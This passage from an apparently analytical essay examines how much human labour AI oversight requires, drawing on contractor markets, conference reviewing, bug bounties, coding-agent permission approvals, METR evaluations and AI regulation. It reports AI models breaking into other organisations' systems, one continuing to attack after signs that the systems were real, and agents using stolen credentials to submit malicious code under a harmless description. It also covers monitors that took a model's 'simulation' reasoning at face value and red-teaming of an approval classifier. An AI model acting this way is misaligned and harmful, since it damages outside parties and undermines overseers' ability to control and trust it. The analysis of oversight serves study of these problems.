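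Payments to contractors have since grown quickly. Mercor (2026) put them at $2 million a day in May 2026, and an undated page on its website gives $4 million. The higher figure is probably from the second half of 2026, because customers spent only $614 million with Mercor in the first half, or about $3.4 million a day on average, according to the research firm Sacra. If the average rate is still $85 an hour, $4 million a day would pay for about 8,000 full-time jobs.

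Mercor's growth overstates the whole industry's growth, because some of its work came from a competitor. In 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, which had been a major supplier of training data to Meta's rivals. Several of those rivals paused their work with Scale AI, and Mercor's head of product told Business Insider that Mercor was picking up projects from them. About a month after the deal, Scale AI cut 14 percent of its staff. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale AI had about 1,300 full-time employees by mid-2026 and cut dozens more jobs in December.

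Companies outside the United States also buy this work from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. Some of that money may pay for simulated software environments in which AI agents practise, rather than for raters.

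Mercor's own figures can also exaggerate the number of jobs. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid" to train models. But *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI, says that only about 30,000 professionals, or 0.6 percent of the network, work on the platform in a given week. The rest are potential workers, and their availability should hold down pay for any task that many of them can do, as newcomers held down the earnings of Autor's estate agents.

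### From general raters to specialists

Developers increasingly want raters with professional training. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes a shift from rote jobs such as data labelling to work for professionals, who can earn $100 an hour or more. Recruiters' advertised rates reach $400 an hour for attorneys who teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

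This is roughly what Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when software takes over the easy part of a job. It doesn't mean that any individual rater is earning more. If a developer stops paying 100 people $20 an hour to choose the better of two answers and instead hires five lawyers at $400 an hour, it spends the same amount and average pay rises twentyfold, but 95 fewer people have work.

Specialists have lost jobs too. In December, Scale AI cut jobs on a team that helps leading developers refine and evaluate their models, work that is closer to research than ordinary labelling is. Faisal attributes the pressure on such suppliers partly to the largest developers doing more of their data work in-house. If so, some of the lost jobs may have moved to those developers rather than disappeared.

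High hourly rates also come with very little security. 凤凰网 describes a writer it calls Katya, who lost her work in content marketing to AI and then took a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that people doing this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. People with few alternatives may accept conditions that others would refuse, so the industry's growth partly reflects how hard it has become to find other work.

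Katya's criteria help explain why developers spend so much on experts. A program can test whether code runs, but until recently no automatic test could tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement was good. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for experts to write standards that can serve as such tests. An expert who spends five hours on one set of criteria at $85 an hour costs $425. If an AI judge uses those criteria to grade 10,000 answers, the expert's work costs about four cents per answer. A person paid the same rate to grade the answers, spending six minutes on each, would cost $8.50 per answer.

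Demand for experts is therefore compatible with both sides of the argument. For now, AI development makes their judgment more valuable, as the case for complementarity predicts. But much of what developers buy helps them automate later judgments, as Catalini, Hui and Wu warn with their "codifier's curse". Spending will stay high only if developers keep needing criteria for new kinds of work. Foody expects that they will, and points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows that nobody has yet evaluated models on. That is a plausible reason to expect several more years of growth, though Foody's company sells the evaluations and would profit from it.

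### The share of checking that people do

The number of human checkers can rise while people do a shrinking share of the checking. Mercor's latest daily payments figure is about 2.7 times its October 2025 level. If pay rates stayed the same and the number of outputs that needed checking grew tenfold, human hours per output would have fallen by 73 percent. The same can happen with outside evaluators. Investigating the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face created new work for three people, but there were about 1,200 agents. Even if each person had worked eight hours a day for six days, together they would have had only about seven minutes per agent.

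Measuring the human share would require data from the same company over several years on the hours people spend judging outputs and the number of outputs that people and AI each judge. The figures from Mercor and Scale AI do not provide this, because their contractors and staff both grade answers and write examples for AI systems to learn from, and the totals do not separate the two. A payment of $85 for an hour's work could be for either.

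Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries probably don't include payments to contractors, which are much larger. Mercor has just over 400 employees. Even if they earned an average of $500,000 a year, the annual AI bill would be about $600 million, less than half of the $1.5 billion that contractors would receive at $4 million a day. So Mercor still appears to spend far more on people than on AI, though its business is supplying people.

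The best indication of how much human feedback a single developer uses comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had discovered its filters against dangerous biological content did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time, and they generated about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, so a count of Anthropic's own staff would not show the size of this workforce.

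The count of 50,000 people, like Mercor's count of 30,000 contractors, overstates the number of full-time jobs. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over eleven months. If each exchange took one to five minutes, their work would equal roughly 1,300 to 6,700 full-time jobs. Not every exchange involved judging an answer, since most of the people could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate a fixed set of responses.

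AI also did most of the work of checking the 133 million exchanges for misuse. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those eleven months for harmful biological content. Human readers would have needed 2.2 million hours at one minute per exchange. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming.

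## Cases in which human checking could not keep up

When more work arrives than people can check, an organisation has four options. If a team can check 100 reports a week and 300 arrive, it can hire more checkers, accept only 100 reports, have software check the other 200, or let them through unchecked. Only hiring creates more work for human checkers. In Gan's formula for the checked share, hiring adds human hours, accepting fewer reports reduces the number of outputs, using software raises the mechanical share, and letting reports through unchecked makes the checked share fall.

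In the cases below, organisations used all four responses, often together. We mostly know about these cases because reviewers fell behind or AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Organisations whose checkers are coping rarely announce it, so the cases can show how shortages arise and how people respond, but not how common shortages are.

### More reviewers but too few area chairs

ICLR, the machine-learning conference, responded to the growth in submissions mostly by recruiting more reviewers. According to Gan and Gan, submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the number of reviewers more than doubled. Papers still received about four reviews each, so the average reviewer must have written at least a fifth fewer reviews than the year before.

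The shortage appeared at the next stage, among the area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach decisions. The conference's new rule requiring authors to review did not apply to area chairs. Their number grew by only 31.9 percent, so the number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An area chair with 40 hours in total would have had almost three and a half hours per paper in 2024 and less than three in 2025. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

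The drafted reviewers may also have been less experienced, but the declines in review length and reviewer confidence that Gan found began before the rule.

It is unclear how much of the growth in submissions AI caused, because the field was expanding quickly before AI could write papers. ICLR is therefore better evidence of what happens when work becomes too much for its checkers than of how AI affects them. The recruitment also created no paid work.

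### Google turned reports away while OpenAI paid more for them

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bug bounty for its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that invalid, AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the engineers and maintainers who review them. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

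The programme had offered $100 to $31,337 per flaw, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. It still accepts reports about the software supply chain. Google is encouraging researchers to use its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements rather than reports.

AI has made reports easy to write, but checking them still takes time. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on each report. If half of the reports are valid, Google needs one hour of review for each valid report. If a flood of automated submissions reduces the valid share to 5 percent, Google needs ten hours. At $100 an hour, reviewing then costs $1,000 per valid report, which is ten times the lowest reward but a small fraction of the highest.

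Google stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in all four tiers of the programme, including its flagship projects. Ideally, a company in this position would keep paying for reports of serious flaws and ignore minor ones, but Google apparently had no easy way to identify the valuable reports before someone read them. Its advanced AI models could have helped with the sorting, but perhaps they were not reliable enough, or building such a system for one fairly narrow programme was not yet worth the effort.

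A month later, OpenAI raised its own bug bounty rewards. *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026) connects the increase to growing worries about AI attacks.

The two decisions are easy to reconcile because plausible reports are abundant, while serious, genuine flaws are scarce and more urgent to find when attackers also have AI. Distinguishing genuine flaws from merely plausible reports takes skilled attention, and Google ran short of it. OpenAI's higher rewards could also increase demand for this work, because they encourage people to submit more reports of every quality.

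Higher rewards are much weaker evidence that human bug hunters are scarce. A bounty pays for the flaw regardless of how the researcher found it, so someone who directs a hundred AI agents may collect more of the money than someone who reads code by hand.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic used AI for most of the checking when it investigated attacks by its own models. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. To find the incidents, the company used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did.

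That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

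People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, that would have taken one person about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. A minute would also have been far too short for the runs that led to the incidents, which each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a small test of the search. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

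People contributed mainly by reconsidering what the incidents meant. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that Claude had read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. Some of the new evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

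AI monitors can also accept a model's reasoning too readily. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident, which the company considers the most worrying of the three it studied in depth. The monitor had concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions in real time caught this behaviour reliably, so the problem doesn't affect every automated check. But it is a real example of the shared blind spots that Catalini, Hui and Wu warn about, and it suggests that an investigation should not rely only on AI to review a model's own explanations.

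### Three investigators and 1,200 agents

The investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had fewer transcripts to read, but much longer ones. Greenblatt and two METR staff members received about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on a shared message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours.

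The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. They used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. If each investigator worked eight hours a day on site, that is about $2,800 of computing per hour of on-site human work.

The analysis agents selected a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. Greenblatt and the METR staff describe several kinds of error:

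- One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- Analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

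GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

AI did most of the reading, although Greenblatt and the METR staff believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they also write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. AI substituted for human readers but complemented the three investigators, whose work would have been much less valuable without it.

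Much of the work the investigators did themselves was checking for missing data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board.

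More human hours would not have removed every obstacle. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. Outsiders can also face limits on what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Approving what coding agents do

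Approvers face the largest increase in volume, because an agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. A programmer who gets 100 requests can click through them in about eight minutes at five seconds each, but reading each one for a minute takes an hour and forty minutes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Users start 25 percent of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

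People who approve 97 percent of requests aren't necessarily careless. If one of 1,000 requests is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only that one makes no mistakes and approves 99.9 percent. Two programmers who each reject 30 requests both have an approval rate of 97 percent, even if only one of them rejected the dangerous request. To find out whether people catch errors, someone has to plant dangerous requests and see whether people reject them.

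In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced the text of one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands. Anthropic's classifier, a program that reviews each action in what the company calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

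Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which makes it possible to calculate what the testers added:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human check added very little, even as a backup to the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

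The study probably understates what programmers can do when their own work is at stake, because the testers used an artificial environment where a dangerous command could not harm anything they cared about. The comparison also leaves out how often each side blocks safe commands, which matters to anyone who uses the system. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode works. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for routine approvals.

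Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

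People are more critical when they have something more meaningful to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect the user's preferences rather than errors in the plan, but those preferences are a reason to ask people. A classifier can recognise a command that would delete a database more easily than it can predict which of two designs a programmer prefers.

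Users also seem to change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude in 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. People can therefore stop approving each action and still monitor the agent. However, the users who stayed long enough to become experienced may already have been different from other users when they began.

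In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. A person now gets involved mainly when the classifier has blocked Claude three times in a row or 20 times in a session, or when Claude asks. This might improve the remaining human checks, since the testers were most alert when they had seen few requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

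Auto mode also needed a different kind of human oversight. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks red-teaming auto mode's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Red-teaming can improve the check on every later action, so the amount of it does not have to grow with the number of actions.

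### What it costs to compare AI with people on long tasks

Evaluators have a different volume problem, because each test now takes people much longer. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has timed people doing the tasks to find this out. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026).

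These tasks have become too short for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, and the human time needed for each comparison has to grow with it. The table shows the cost of having three people attempt each of 50 tasks at $150 an hour.

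| Length of each task | Total human hours | Cost | Working time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | $22,500 | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $180,000 | 1 day |
| 27 hours | 4,050 | $607,500 | more than 3 days |
| 270 hours | 40,500 | $6.1 million | nearly 7 weeks |

A large AI company could afford even the cost in the last row, but a non-profit evaluator might not. Waiting seven weeks for each attempt would also be awkward when new models arrive every few months. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) had already warned in April that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

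METR could hire many more people, but it has partly turned to estimates instead. The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An estimate costs much less than weeks of skilled work, but it can be wrong.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much such errors matter. METR's original analysis treated the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when few people had tried a task, and used rougher estimates when nobody had succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27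 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

The doubling time changed much less, by under 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long by the same proportion, the horizons are wrong but their growth rate is not. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate.

Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. Better AI therefore makes good human comparison data both more valuable and more expensive, and evaluators may end up buying less of it.

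Some measurements need human participants, however expensive, because they measure what AI does for people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An AI agent working alone could not have shown this difference. But the participants were subjects rather than checkers, and a developer needs only a limited number of them for each model.

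People also still had an advantage in designing the tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to invent new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task has a clear score that a model could practise against, which fits Cotton-Barratt's view that such work is harder to automate. METR's staff may have been strict because they were judging possible replacements for their own work, but they would have had strong reason to use any proposal that was clearly good.

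## Whether law, liability and independence keep people in the role

An organisation may employ a human overseer even when AI does the checking better, for example because a law requires a person or because the public wouldn't trust a company checked by its own software. Better software doesn't by itself reduce this demand, but the demand may not create many jobs, and the overseers may not catch many errors.

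### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, companies that build these systems have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
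- stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The organisations must also monitor the systems and suspend use of any that appears dangerous.

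Both articles refer to "natural persons", so another AI system cannot fill the role, however accurate it is. Neither sets a general minimum for how much output a person must look at. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities.

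Oversight rules can differ greatly in how many hours of human work they require. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen 50,000 job applications a year. Having one trained person monitor the results for four hours a week, or about 200 hours a year, might satisfy Article 26 of the EU AI Act. A rule that required two people to spend three minutes each on every application would take 5,000 hours. In such a job, the amount of oversight work left for people depends more on the wording of the rule than on what AI can do.

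These duties have not started yet. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, reports that the requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists human oversight among the delayed obligations. If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold between the original start date and December 2, 2027.

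The two articles don't cover most people who check AI for its developers. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, but it doesn't require people to carry it out, so an automated red-teamer like Anthropic's Anvil could do much of the work. The Act therefore leaves red-teamers unprotected even though they still find weaknesses that AI misses, while it protects some approvers, who have done badly in tests.

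### Audit rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require an outside audit.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers who use certain hiring software to have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The main calculation is a ratio of selection rates. If the software selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A spreadsheet can do this, so the law creates demand for an independent auditor rather than for a person's skill at finding bias.

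The law may not create much demand either. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers and found public audit reports from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software.

Congress has not required outside audits of the most advanced models. Leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report no new laws since Dario Amodei called for a slowdown earlier that month.

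### Amodei's proposals and their critics

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
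- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

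The second and third principles would create paid work for outsiders, and the fourth could give them time to do it. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. METR's latest assessment of Anthropic took 78 days, so it would fit only if the wait were near the top of that range. It took far longer than the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The principle on testing specifies which organisations would do the testing, but they could use software for most of it.

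David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are backing rules that burden their smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the costs are fixed, so big laboratories with one family of models can absorb them, but they are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an outside assessment cost $2 million, it would equal 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 20 percent for one that brings in $10 million.

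The strength of this objection depends on whom the law covers. Under a revenue threshold like California's, the smaller company would pay nothing, and Amodei's principles are explicitly about frontier models. But an exemption has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, a rule that protects large companies from competition could create as many auditing jobs as one that protects the public.

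In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a different criticism of Amodei's first essay in September, asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. The November essay partly answers this criticism, since Amodei writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

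Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to expect a veto from the Trump administration. Federal law might create a lot of work for outside evaluators, but the prospect is still too uncertain to plan a career around.

### Who answers for a release

Courts can order a person or a company to pay for harm, but not an AI model, which owns nothing. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could hold the airline responsible without an employee having approved the chatbot's answer.

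The legal standard partly determines whether liability creates demand for human checkers. Under negligence law, a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, so a record of human review can help its defence even if the reviewers rarely found anything. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was, so it gains from human review only if the review prevents harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

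An insurer that pays for the damage has a similar interest in results. Suppose a release has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 million of damage, and the company can choose between these checks:

| Check | Cost of the check | Chance of damage | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Human only | $300,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| AI only | $20,000 | 0.8% | $400,000 | $420,000 |
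| Both | $320,000 | 0.7% | $350,000 | $670,000 |

Without AI, the human check is worth paying for. Once an AI check is in place, adding a person saves $50,000 in expected damage and costs $300,000. To justify that cost, the person would have to lower the chance of damage by another 0.6 percentage points, which is three quarters of the remaining risk.

Real insurers do not know these probabilities, because new models have no long record of claims. One flaw can also affect many customers at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 2 percent risk, an insurer can expect about 20 claims. But if they all use the same model and the risk comes from the same flaw, there will usually be no claims and occasionally 1,000. An insurer might refuse to cover such a risk, or demand an outside assessment of the model first. That assessment would create work for independent evaluators but not for people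 who approve individual outputs.

Insurance and liability are not enough for the largest disasters, because the damage could cost more than everything the company owns is worth. This is a reason for governments to require testing before release instead of relying on compensation afterwards.

Companies may also keep a person in the process to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An approver who clicks through hundreds of requests a day could easily end up in this position. But employers generally have to pay for mistakes that employees make at work, so a scapegoat protects a company's reputation more than its money.

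### Whether an AI auditor can be independent

People trust an auditor partly because the auditor does not gain from a favourable result. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A model the company built cannot meet this standard in any useful sense, because the company chose how to train it, can change it and controls who sees its findings. The model could be an excellent internal checker, but outsiders would have no good reason to trust its findings.

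A rival's model would have the opposite conflict, since its owner might profit from a bad verdict. Using it might also expose the audited company's secrets to a competitor. An auditor could reduce both problems by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. But that would not remove shared blind spots. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

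A public body with no commercial stake in the result could run an AI auditor, although a government that buys AI from the company, or wants its country to lead in AI, also has an interest. The public body's model would probably be weaker than the newest model it had to judge. Such a judge can replace at most half of the human labels under the conditions of the theorem by Dorner and colleagues. A public AI auditor would therefore save a lot of work but still need people to check it.

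Independent human evaluators already use AI from the companies they investigate. The three people who studied OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face relied on an OpenAI model for most of the analysis. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the latest assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Such evaluators don't do all the reading themselves, but they are independent because they choose the questions and decide what to conclude, which may take only a handful of people.

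### Access and labour in METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent August 12 to October 29 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment and held about fifteen interviews, and that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

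The public learned something from this that it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

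METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on other occasions too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

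But readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning in the latest assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose only that the redactions existed and where its findings depended on the redacted material. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

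Access limited what the public could see more than labour did. The public would not have seen the redacted evidence even if METR had sent 25 people instead of two and a half. Access was less of a limit for METR itself, which called its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). More staff might have helped METR interpret what it saw, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models, which would have taken more work.

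An evaluator's time is more useful with better access, so access and evaluators are complements. For example, in METR's October review of another part of the August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. Outsiders apparently have less freedom to publish when they have seen more.

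Legal powers could change this more than hiring could. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. Under Amodei's first principle, companies would share key sensitive information with regulators or independent evaluators. A second group could then check METR's reasoning, even if the public still could not.

Evaluators also lack agreed standards to audit against. Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is not yet mature enough for "auditing", because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. This lack of standards makes expert judgment more valuable for now. If clear standards emerge, they will make audits more credible but also easier to automate.

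### Whether the overseers that laws require can do the job

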